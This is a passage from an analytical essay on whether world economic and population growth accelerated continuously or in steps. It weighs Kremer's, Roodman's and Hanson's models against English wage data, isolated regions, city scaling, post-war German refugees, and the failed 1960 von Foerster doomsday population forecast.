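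Christiano is less persuaded. He had fitted curves to simulated histories in which growth accelerates continuously but randomly, and found that two exponential pieces often fit those well too. He also asked whether researchers define "intensive agriculture" independently of population growth. If they date its beginning by the rise in population, it cannot explain that rise. Garfinkel did not know whether they do. The number of remains may also change because people live differently and make different objects, even if population growth stays the same. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are almost useless for choosing between the models.

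### Extra constants and the centuries after 1500

Christiano prefers continuous acceleration mainly because of its simplicity and the better data after 1500. A model with three growth rates has extra constants, which make it easier to fit the data but also spread the same initial probability over many more combinations of values, so each combination starts out less probable. He thinks the belief in two separate revolutions comes from the same kind of informal judgement as the population guesses, and that Garfinkel therefore cannot reject the guesses for being informal and keep the revolutions.

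World growth rose over several centuries after 1500, from 0.19% a year before 1700 to about 2% by 1900. This rise fits poorly with a sudden switch between two constant rates and better with Hanson's centuries-long transition.

Christiano also measures the evidence in doublings of output instead of years, because he expects growth to speed up after a certain number of doublings. He therefore gives roughly equal weight to the time before 10,000 BCE, the farming era from 10,000 BCE to 1500, and the centuries since. Losing the farming-era data would remove at most a third of the evidence for his view. Someone who expects growth to speed up at random dates would give the long farming era far more weight, so the choice of unit already favours one kind of model.

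Garfinkel replies that a real transition need not look like the sum of two exponentials, especially in world totals, because new methods spread unevenly. He also considers the data for 1500 to 1800 poor. He recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also raised population in Europe and China between 1500 and 1800. This one-off gain could make underlying growth look faster than it was, though it was partly a result of earlier progress because it depended on better shipping.

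The record since 1500 is therefore strong evidence against an abrupt switch in world growth, but much weaker evidence against a transition lasting several centuries, because such a transition would also make growth rise decade after decade.

### The case for a one-off transition

Garfinkel prefers a single transition, in which some barrier to growth disappeared or a new feedback began, mostly for reasons that don't come from the growth data. Before industrialization, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited how much energy each person could use. China's growth between 200 and 1800 came largely from new crops, new farmland and better-functioning markets, whereas science and machinery have mattered much more since then.

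Economic historians also tend to describe a change in how growth worked. In Robert Allen's account, trade raised wages in England, and high wages combined with cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable there. Invention then became continuous and spread to other countries. Growth theorists have modelled this kind of transition, including in one model where an industrial sector overtakes agriculture once technology is advanced enough.

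Christiano objects that a long list of differences between farming and industrial economies makes a sudden change less likely, because total growth would rise smoothly if institutions, education, energy and finance each changed at random times. Garfinkel answers that these all changed within the same few centuries and that historians see causal links between them, although he finds none of the explanations fully satisfying. Roodman adds that economists' broad notion of technology already includes institutions and culture, and that more people may mean more societies trying out different arrangements. Garfinkel doubts that institutions accumulate the way ideas do.

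The location of the Industrial Revolution is also hard to explain with the continuous model. If more people produce more ideas, it is odd that the decisive inventions came from Britain when China had about thirty times as many people. Christiano attributes this to chance. He guesses that a forecast made in the year 1000 using Roodman's model would have a standard deviation of 500 to 1,000 years for the date of take-off, so a British lead of a few centuries needs no special explanation. Garfinkel cites estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by a quarter, which suggests that China was not close behind. But with this much randomness, the model is compatible with almost any regional history, so regional history provides little support for it.

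The Industrial Revolution is somewhat surprising under Roodman's model. When he fits the model to data up to 1700, it gives only about a 10% chance of an outcome as extreme as output in 1820. This is mild evidence for a break, but far from enough to reject the model.

The economic historian Anton Howes argues that an invention's effect on total output depends on the size of the sector that uses it. A great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was agricultural. Technology could therefore have improved faster and faster in small sectors for centuries while total growth stayed low, until those sectors became large and total growth rose quickly. This could partly reconcile the two views.

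Garfinkel also reasons that if growth has jumped twice, a simple count gives better than even odds of at least one more jump. He considers this probability high, though lower than the one from extrapolating a hyperbola.

### English productivity from 1250 to 1870

England has much better records than the world as a whole. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use wages and population to estimate productivity without first having to estimate output. In the simplest version of their method,

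log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log number of workers

α measures how strongly wages fall when more people work the same land, and once it is known, any remaining change in wages must come from productivity. The Black Death provides a way to measure α, because it reduced the workforce for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70, so 1% fewer workers raised wages by about 0.7%.

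Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose. As population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above the level implied by the earlier relation between population and wages.

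The table shows productivity growth per decade in three versions of the model. Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the third, which lets land become less important to production after 1760.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600–1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital and declining importance of land | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Growth begins around 1600 in every version, but the speed-up after 1810 depends heavily on how land is treated. In the preferred version, the 95% intervals for the growth rate are 1% to 4% between 1600 and 1810 and 3% to 8% after 1810, so the second speed-up may have been small. The date of the first speed-up is also less certain than the table suggests. In the simple version, there is a 60% probability that it came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680.

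These results weaken the idea that growth was flat until about 1800 and then jumped. They better fit a longer transition, such as the one in Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias, where growth accelerates from 1600 to 1900. However, the model cannot show that growth moved in steps, because it assumes constant growth between two breaks, one of them fixed at 1810. Within the second period, the simple version gives growth of 3.2% a decade for 1600–1640, 4.2% for 1640–1680 and 4.5% for 1680–1810, which looks more like a gradual rise.

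An estimate of zero growth before 1600 doesn't rule out continuous acceleration, because very slow growth would be hard to detect. In Kremer's data, world population grew by 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500. His model implies that productivity grew α times as fast as population, or by about 0.4% a decade. This figure is well within the simple version's 95% interval for English productivity growth before 1600, which runs from −1% to 2%.

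Roodman's preferred fit is harder to reconcile with England. It implies that world output grew by 2.6% a decade between 1000 and 1500. If England's population had grown at that rate with steady incomes, productivity would have risen by about 1.8% a decade in the simple version, just inside the interval. In the preferred version, where α is 0.54, productivity would have risen by 1.4% a decade, slightly above the upper limit of about 1%. This counts a little against Roodman's constants, but England was one small country and need not have followed the world average. Its growth after 1600 may also have come partly from trade and from methods developed elsewhere, such as printing. If so, 1600 is not the starting date for the world.

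The declining importance of land is the better evidence for a change of regime. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860, as coal replaced energy that had needed farmland or forest. Coal supplied 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700 and 92% in 1850. The fixed supply of land was therefore limiting growth less, as Garfinkel's account of a one-off transition requires. But the change took at least a century, and coal use had been growing for much longer.

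The English data also cast doubt on estimates of ancient output based on population and near-subsistence incomes. Such estimates work best if population adjusts quickly when people become richer. England's population took more than a century to recover half of a loss from plague, and about 350 years in the preferred version of the model. When the model allows for changes in the number of days people worked, productivity growth of only 3% a decade is enough to double real wages in the long run. If ancient populations responded as slowly as England's, incomes could have stayed well above or below the assumed $400 for centuries, and population figures would leave out much of the growth and decline in output.

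## Comparisons of separate populations, cities and countries

Population and technology rose together throughout history, so a single time series for the whole world cannot show which drove the other. Kremer concedes that some other variable, or a sequence of particular historical events, might explain the pattern. A stricter test compares groups of different sizes at the same date. If people make one another more productive, larger groups should have advanced further than smaller ones that started with the same technology.

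### Regions cut off by rising seas

When the polar ice melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas nearly ended contact among the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. He assumes that all five regions started with the same population density, so larger regions started with more people. The table shows how the regions compared when contact resumed around 1500.

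| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians hunted and gathered, as did Tasmanians, who lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. Kremer takes this comparison from Jared Diamond's *Discover* article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. *The archaeology of isolation?* finds that they had no boats,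 so they were truly isolated.

If population had no effect on technology, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance only 1 time in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. But a larger landmass also has more climates and more wild species that people can domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate these advantages from the effect of population. A drought or an epidemic could also have wiped out the few people on Flinders Island, however inventive they were.

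Kremer also tests the size of the differences. In his model, a region's density after t years of isolation is

density = 1 / (1/d₀ − (g/m) × T × t)

where d₀ is the starting density, T is land area, g is research productivity per person and m is land's share in production. He chooses g/m so that the formula gives the Old World's actual density, then applies the same value elsewhere. The model correctly gives Tasmania and Australia similar densities, although Australia is more than a hundred times larger. For the Americas it gives less than a sixth of the recorded density.

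The Old World figure is also very sensitive to g/m. Raising g/m by 1% makes density infinite before 1500, and lowering it by 1% reduces density to only 1.9 people per km². The fitted g/m is about six times the value from Kremer's own regression on world population. He gets closer for the Americas, at 0.2 people per km², by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The order of the regions is therefore better evidence for the theory than the fitted densities.

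### Population size and toolkits

Tasmania also inspired a theory of how small groups lose technology. In Joseph Henrich's 2004 model, each young person tries to copy the most skilled adult. Most learners do worse than the adult they copy, but a few do better. A large group probably includes at least one learner who matches or beats the best adult, so its skills improve over the generations, but a small group may have no such learner, and its skills decline.

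This result depends on how people learn. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations in which group size makes no difference if learners copy the most common behaviour or learn only from a parent. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) also disputes the facts about Tasmania. Henrich contrasted about 24 Tasmanian tools with hundreds more on the mainland, but researchers who counted the tools of Aboriginal groups found no group with hundreds.

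Comparisons of many societies give mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* finds that islands with few people had simpler marine tools around the time of early European contact.

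Among hunter-gatherers, the environment, in particular the risk of food shortages, seems to matter more than population size. *Expanding the causal menu* cites a tally in which more than two thirds of tests failed to support an effect of population size. Some of those failures may reflect poor measurement. On a continent, neighbouring groups can copy one another, so a group's size understates the number of people it learns from. The Oceania study makes this objection to two earlier tests, which had no data on contact between groups.

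*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* also reports laboratory evidence against the theory. Participants built paper planes after seeing the designs of one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distances increased over successive rounds only when participants saw a single design. Several designs may have been too much to remember. However, spending a few minutes making paper planes is unlike serving an apprenticeship or working in a market where people can specialise.

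Even the favourable studies only partly test the gradualist model. The number of tools at one date measures the level of technology, not how fast it improves. Better tools also feed more people, so better technology could have caused the larger populations. The contrast between farmers and foragers is still informative, because if population size began to matter only with farming, a model of continuous acceleration should start around 10,000 BCE, not a million years ago.

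Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, look at growth rates instead of tools. They infer population from radiocarbon dates in eight world regions and find that growth rose with population during prehistoric booms, as it did in western countries during the Industrial Revolution. Their equation is

growth per generation = R − c × N − w/N

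where N is population and R, c and w are positive constants. The term c × N represents competition. The term w/N represents the disadvantage of having too few people to cooperate. It shrinks towards zero as population rises, so cooperation can never raise growth above R. This allows small populations to accelerate but rules out a singularity.

The method also makes a finding of acceleration more likely. Lima and colleagues fit the equation only to periods of expansion, and they average the data over 200 years, which turns even a sudden jump in growth into a gradual rise.

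### Wages and patents in cities

Cities provide hundreds of cases and much better data. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, fit the relation

Y = Y₀ × N^β

where N is a city's population, Y is a total such as all wages paid there, and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, the amount per person is the same in cities of every size. If β is above 1, people in larger cities have or produce more each.

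| Quantity | Cities | β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 361 in the US | 1.12 | +9% |
| New patents | 331 in the US | 1.27 | +21% |
| Economic output | 295 in China | 1.15 | +11% |
| Economic output | 37 in Germany | 1.13 | +9% |
| Serious crimes | 287 in the US | 1.16 | +12% |
| Household electricity use | 377 in Germany | 1.00 | none |
| Road surface | 29 in Germany | 0.83 | −11% |

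Bettencourt and colleagues take the values above 1 as a sign that wealth and invention come from contact between people. Contact also helps crime and disease spread, which would explain why they rise in much the same way.

They then turn the relation into a model of growth. Suppose that a city needs an amount R each year to maintain each inhabitant and an amount E to add a new one. If Y pays for both,

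growth rate of N = (Y₀/E) × N^(β−1) − R/E

This is the deterministic part of Roodman's model, with B = β − 1 and a constant rate of depreciation. A β of 1.15 gives B = 0.15, well below his estimate of 0.55 for world output. But any positive B leads to a singularity once the city is large enough to grow.

Bettencourt and colleagues expect limited resources to end growth in stagnation or collapse unless a major innovation restarts it under new conditions. Each restart begins with a larger population, so the next crisis comes sooner and innovations must arrive faster and faster. In their formula, the time before each crisis is roughly proportional to N^(1−β), where N is the starting population, so with β = 1.15 it shrinks by about 10% each time N doubles. If every cycle doubled the population, infinitely many cycles would together last only about ten times as long as the first, so innovation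 only postpones the singularity in this model.

The model assumes that a city that grows will come to resemble today's larger cities. This is doubtful, partly because the measured advantage of large cities is small enough for the choice of boundaries to matter. Bettencourt and colleagues include surrounding areas from which many people commute, but concede that more detailed definitions would be desirable. A boundary that leaves out a tenth of the residents but none of the jobs raises measured output per resident by 11%, as much as doubling the population does in the Chinese data.

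Sorting is a more serious problem. Skilled people may move to large cities, which would raise average wages there without making anyone more productive. Suppose skilled workers earn twice as much as others. If they made up 30% of the workforce in a large city and 20% in a city half its size, that alone would produce nearly all of the 9% difference in wages. To separate sorting from the effect of size, researchers need cases in which people did not choose where to live.

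### Refugees in post-war Germany

Between 1945 and 1950, about 8 million ethnic German refugees from eastern Europe arrived in West Germany and raised its population by nearly 20%. Bombing had destroyed much of the housing in the cities, so the American and British military governments sent most refugees to rural areas with intact houses, whether or not there was work. They also restricted later moves.

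In *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, Peters (2022) compares about 500 counties that received different numbers of refugees, after allowing for earlier population density, wartime destruction and other differences. A county where refugees' share of the 1950 population was ten percentage points higher had about 13% more people that year and a larger share of its workers in manufacturing. Income per head was no different in 1950, but by 1961 it was 5% to 6% higher.

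Peters explains the delay with a model in which a larger workforce attracts new firms, whose ideas make further ideas easier to develop. In this model, the long-run effect of population on productivity is more than three times the short-run effect, and the refugees lower West Germany's income per head by about 3% at first but raise it by about 12% after 25 years. These national figures depend on the model because comparing counties cannot show how much they all gained or lost together.

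The county results also depend on how one measures income. Ciccone and Nimczik (2024) point out in *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, a comment on the paper, that Peters's figures for 1961 divide output by the population plus twice the net number of incoming commuters, rather than by the population alone. With output per resident, the gain from ten more percentage points of refugees is about 3% to 5% and is not significant at the 5% level in any version. With output per worker, the gain is 6% to 8% and clearly significant.

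Peters (2024) accepts in *Update regarding data source* that the paper's wording caused confusion, but says output per worker was always the preferred measure. The results hardly change when he uses the new figures for workers. The evidence for higher productivity therefore still holds, but the evidence that residents became richer is weak.

Ciccone and Nimczik also criticize how Peters uses each county's distance from the regions the refugees had left to try to confirm a causal effect. Peters assumes that distance from the East German border affected growth equally in every state. When Ciccone and Nimczik let this effect differ in Bavaria, the estimated effect of refugees becomes negative and statistically insignificant. The main remaining evidence for a causal effect is then the comparison of otherwise similar counties.

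*The Long-Run Effects of Immigration* (Ciccone and Nimczik, 2024) gives stronger evidence by comparing towns close to the former border between the French and American occupation zones in south-west Germany. France admitted few refugees to its zone until 1948, while the United States admitted many. Population density had never differed significantly between the two sides before the war, but it has been about 20% higher on the American side since 1950. Output per worker there is now 13% higher, hourly wages 8% higher and rents 12% higher. Firms and workers are also better matched, and there is more patenting.

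Ciccone and Nimczik find no sign that education, occupation policies or a nearby motorway explains the gap. It is still surprisingly large, since in American cities a population 20% larger goes with wages only about 2% higher, a quarter of the difference across the border. Some of the gap may exist because firms chose the busier side, in which case the combined gain for the two sides would be smaller.

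These studies support the idea that people make one another more productive, and they follow the effect for decades. But they find a higher level of productivity, not a permanently higher growth rate. Peters's estimates rule out endless growth from a single increase in population. None of these comparisons tests whether higher productivity in turn supports more people, machines or research, as acceleration requires.

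### Large countries and falling research productivity

Comparisons of countries seem to contradict the theory, because large countries do not grow faster than small ones. The same seems true over longer periods. In Kremer's figures, China had more people than Europe or India in 200 BCE, but its population grew the least, proportionally, by 1975. It grew about 20-fold from 42 million, compared with about 24-fold from 26 million in Europe and about 25-fold from 31 million in India.

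Kremer nevertheless finds that growth rose with population within each region. An extra billion people was associated with growth 1.55 percentage points faster in Europe, 1.21 points faster in China and 4.08 points faster in India, compared with 0.52 points for the world. The higher regional figures make sense if ideas crossed borders. China had more than a third of the world's people in 1800, so if its share stayed the same, a billion more people in China would mean nearly three billion more in the world. If so, the three regions largely repeat the evidence from the world series.

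Because countries share ideas, a country's own population matters little, and the theory is hard to test by comparing countries. Kremer adds that differences in research productivity per person, which depend partly on institutions, often outweigh differences in population.

Evidence on research productivity seems to contradict acceleration more directly. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research effort has risen while the growth it yields per researcher has fallen or, in their phrase, that ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman considers the contradiction "somewhat more apparent than real", because a rising number of researchers can more than offset the fall.

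The table shows how this works in a version of Kremer's model with φ = 0 and a land share of one third, so population at subsistence rises with the cube of technology. All figures are relative to the starting point.

| Stage | Technology | Population | Growth per researcher | Growth of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Population follows technology | 2 | 8 | 1/2 | 4 |
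| Population follows technology | 4 | 64 | 1/4 | 16 |
| Population has stopped growing | 8 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 |

In every row, each doubling of technology halves research productivity. The growth rate still quadruples with each doubling as long as the population also grows eightfold, but it halves once the population stops growing. Bloom and colleagues' evidence comes from the past century, when higher output no longer led to larger families in rich countries, so it is more informative about future growth than about the earlier acceleration.

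How fast research productivity falls still matters, and estimates of it depend on how one measures growth and research effort. In the earlier example, percentage growth stays constant while technology doubles and the number of researchers rises eightfold, which gives φ = −2. If growth is additive instead, as *Is Growth Additive?* (2026) finds, percentage growth halves as technology doubles. With the same eightfold rise in researchers, percentage growth per researcher falls to a sixteenth, which gives φ = −3.

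Miscounting researchers could move the estimate the other way. Many people once invented things without having research jobs, so part of the measured increase in researchers may come from hiring such people. If inventive effort really rose only fourfold, φ is −1. The table compares the three cases, using Jones's formula for long-run growth and Kremer's for the scale effect B in a population at subsistence.

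| Case | φ | Growth per person if population grows 1% a year | Past B if land's share is 1/3 | Past B if land's share is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort rose only fourfold | −1 | 0.5% | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Constant percentage growth | −2 | 0.33% | 0 | 0.7 |
| Additive growth | −3 | 0.25% | −0.33 | 0.6 |

Additive growth therefore lowers the forecast for an economy that relies on human researchers by about a quarter. It can affect the explanation of the past much more. With a land share of one third, a φ of −3 would have made population growth slow down over time. Kremer's mechanism can then explain the acceleration only if land played a smaller role or ideas were easier to find in the past than they are now.

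## How earlier extrapolations turned out

For a growth model, predicting data its author had not seen is a harder test than fitting past data. Such tests are rare for long-run growth because a forecast for the next century takes a century to check. The most famous one concerns world population, and its final date passed in November 2026. For world output, Hanson and Roodman each refitted their models to the earlier part of the record and compared the forecasts with what happened next.

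### The 1960 population forecast

Von Foerster and colleagues gathered 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years, and tried to exclude any that merely repeated another. Using least squares, they arrived at

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

with a typical error of 7%. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years, and population then becomes infinite. The exact day was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

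In this formula, the doubling time is always about half the time left. It predicted that population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

Von Foerster and his co-authors also tested their curve themselves. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Charlemagne's and Elizabeth's errors would have been about a quarter of the time then left until that date, and Napoleon's about a seventh. But the date itself came from the curve, so the test shows only that older population estimates lie near the same curve as newer ones.

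The real test of the formula is how well it predicts population after 1960. The table compares its predictions with United Nations mid-year estimates and with a simpler forecast in which population keeps growing at 1.9% a year, the rate of the 1950s. Populations are in billions, and growth rates are yearly averages since the date in the row above.

| Year | 1960 formula | Constant 1.9% growth | Actual population | Growth in the formula | Actual growth |
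|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 131 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 30% | 0.9% |

For three decades the formula underestimated the population. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the singularity. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. After that it failed quickly. Even if the singularity is moved to 2032, the latest date within the margin of error, the formula gives about 27 billion people for 2025.

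The formula's three decades of good forecasts are weaker evidence for the hyperbola than they seem, because constant growth at 1.9% gave a closer forecast for every later year in the table. The formula's growth rate also became inaccurate well before its population figures did. Actual growth peaked in the 1960s and fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s, but population was by then about 10% above the curve, and the curve did not catch up until the 1990s. This explains why *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s, some fifteen years earlier than MacEachern does.

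### How seriously the authors meant it

When the forecast appeared, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* credited von Foerster with "earnest and scholarly equations" and described him as the latest person to predict human extinction. The original paper is more playful. Von Foerster and his coauthors ran the formula backwards and found that the first human would have lived 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. They also wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

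In the forecast's final month, *Science*, which had originally published it, ran a reassessment by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall credits the original paper for its modelling approach and early successes, and describes its eventual failure. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, objects that Birchenall overlooks its irony. Rocha says von Foerster wanted to show that a model with unchanging constants is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself, and to encourage people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did.

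The paper partly supports this reading. Its subtitle makes the singularity conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years, and its last part calls for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat". But the authors were serious about the mechanism behind the curve, and concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, as it had for the previous hundred. Food production has kept up so far. Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, even though they could have fed more.

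Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that the world would have to cut its birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family, to hold population constant. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned proposals to tax larger families. The birth rate has since fallen by roughly half, as Shendruk notes, in most countries without any such control. An analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) finds that the world is probably now below replacement fertility, the level at which each generation just replaces the one before. Population is still growing because people live longer and because many of those alive today are young enough to have children. Von Foerster and his co-authors did allow for smaller families, but only as the result of a deliberate policy. Cohen criticizes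 von Foerster for never allowing for people choosing to have them.

### Later dates and a predicted peak

Later authors refitted the hyperbola. *Hominid evolution* (2010) uses population data up to 2000 and puts the singularity at about 2040. The data do not determine this date well. Johansen and Sornette had tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 with data up to 2000, and all three gave reasonable fits with slightly different exponents.

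Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plots 1/population against time using data up to 2023. On this plot, a hyperbola is a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000, about thirty years before that date, they rise above the line, which means that population was lower than the hyperbola predicts. By this measure, the 1960 formula described two centuries of population growth well and gave a singularity date close to the fitted line's.

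Yakovenko then changes the formula so that it bends away from zero:

population = 263 / √((2030 − year)² + 32²)

in billions. Far from 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the curve is a hyperbola. Near 2030 it levels off at 8.23 billion, then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. Early evidence is against this. United Nations estimates put population at 8.23 billion in the middle of 2025, when it was still growing by about 0.85% a year, twice the rate in Yakovenko's formula. He uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but the difference amounts to a few months of growth.

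The physicist Sergei Kapitza had already tried a similar correction. In 1996 he proposed a curve on which population levels off without falling, and predicted that the number of people added each year would peak around 2007. He later moved the predicted peak to 2000. Yakovenko points out that by then the yearly increase had peaked and begun to fall.

Population cannot be infinite, so both repairs use a convenient curve that keeps it finite. Many curves do this, and they give very different populations for 2060. The mathematics of the hyperbola does not help to choose among them. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola as an approximation to an equation in which growth per person is proportional to e^(K × population), where K is a positive constant. The approximation replaces e^(K × population) with 1 + K × population and fails as the singularity approaches. But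 the terms it omits are all positive, so the full equation gives even faster growth. Predicting the slowdown would have required information about families.

### Hanson's models after 1900 and after 2000

Hanson tested both versions of his growth-mode model by refitting them to data that ended in 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. The sum of four exponential terms gave a 35-fold increase in world output, compared with 37-fold in his data. The CES version, which allows slow transitions between modes, gave a 22-fold increase. The forecasts average 3.6% and 3.1% growth a year, compared with an actual average of 3.6%.

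These are good forecasts for a whole century, but the sum's success is less impressive because Hanson already knew how the twentieth century had turned out when he chose to use four terms. An analyst in 1900 who used fewer terms could have missed the fastest one, which doubles about every 15 years and became the largest only in 1903 in Hanson's full fit. The next fastest term doubles every 58 years, so it grows only 3.3-fold in a century.

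The other difficulty is choosing which measure of growth to compare the forecasts with. Hanson's data include DeLong's fourfold adjustment for better and more varied goods. If half of this adjustment falls after 1900, the unadjusted increase is about 18-fold. The next table therefore gives the outcome with and without the adjustment. The forecasts for 2000–2019 come from the models Hanson fitted to data up to 2000. The recorded doubling over those years comes from Roodman, and the adjusted figure assumes that goods kept improving at the same rate.

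| Period | Sum of exponentials | CES version | Recorded, with the adjustment | Recorded, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 35-fold | 22-fold | 37-fold | about 18-fold |
| 2000–2019 | 2.4-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.0-fold |

The forecasts use adjusted data, so it is fairer to compare them with the adjusted outcome. By that comparison, the sum of exponentials did well in both periods, but the CES version forecast too little growth before 2000 and too much afterwards.

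The CES version's forecasts for this century depend on growth speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. According to its constants, the doubling time should have fallen from 14 years in 2000 to 12 years in 2025, and output should have grown 3.8-fold over that period. World output took 19 years to double, or 16 with the adjustment. At that pace, it would have grown 2.5-fold by 2025, or 3.0-fold with the adjustment, but it probably grew less because of the 2020 recession. The sum of exponentials gives 3.1-fold growth.

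The CES fit to data up to 1900 gave a final doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as the full fit, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. The agreement on doubling time does not show that it is right, because both fits extrapolate from the early part of a transition that lasts over 400 years. The world economy has never grown at the rate they imply for the end of the transition, and growth since 2000 is evidence against that rate.

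It also counts against Hanson's projection, based on the 6.3-year figure, that output will double in weeks in the next mode. The sum of exponentials has forecast better and also allows a much slower next mode. However, it is a poor guide to timing. If the present mode had lasted for as many doublings as the previous one, a new mode would have begun in 1963.

### Roodman's model, one observation at a time

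A hyperbola for world output failed sooner than the one for population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* fits a hyperbola to output from year 1 to 1973, and the curve goes to infinity on 23 July 2005. It puts output in 2000 at about $560 trillion in 1990 dollars, fifteen times the actual figure.

Roodman's model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of outcomes for each date and has to be tested differently. For each observation, Roodman fits the model only to the observations before it. He then simulates 10,000 continuations, allowing for uncertainty about the model's constants, and finds the percentile of the simulated values at which the real figure falls. Before about 1500, there are too few observations for this to work reliably. After that, a good model should produce percentiles scattered around 50.

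The results stay on one side of the predicted median for long runs. World output was surprisingly high in the first century of the industrial era, and every observation since 1960 has been surprisingly low. If each observation were equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six from 1970 to 2019 would fall below it only one time in 64.

The model therefore errs in both directions, not only towards fast growth. In the nineteenth century it would have predicted too little growth. Once the data included the rapid growth up to 1960, the fitted curve became steeper just as growth stopped accelerating, so the model predicted too much. Hanson's CES version made the same two errors.

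World output grew by 3.4% a year both from 1970 to 1990 and from 1990 to 2019, so a forecaster who assumed in 1990 that growth would stay constant would have been almost exactly right. Roodman's preferred fit gives 5.4% for the later period. But the accuracy of a constant-growth forecast depends on when it begins. A forecaster who extended the 4.8% rate of 1950–1970 would have put output in 2019 at twice its actual level.

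The predicted date of the explosion has also kept moving later. When Roodman added the data for 2000–2019, the median date moved from 2031 to 2047, so the explosion was only three years closer after nineteen years. Repeatedly fitting a hyperbola to an economy that grows at a constant rate would produce this pattern, because the time left in the formula depends on the current growth rate, which is not rising.

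DeLong's data up to 2000 give a median date of 2022, which has passed. The model gave even odds of a later date, so this alone does not refute it. Growth since 2000 is stronger evidence against the model. A median wait of 22 years implies growth of roughly 9% a year at the start, and the world economy has grown at well under half that rate.

### Productivity that rises by constant amounts

Hanson expects growth to be constant between transitions, and Roodman expects it to rise. Neither expects percentage growth to fall steadily while technology continues to improve, but this is what Jones and colleagues find for total factor productivity in *Is Growth Additive?*. They compare two models:

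additive: productivity = last year's productivity + b + noise

exponential: productivity = last year's productivity × (1 + g) × noise

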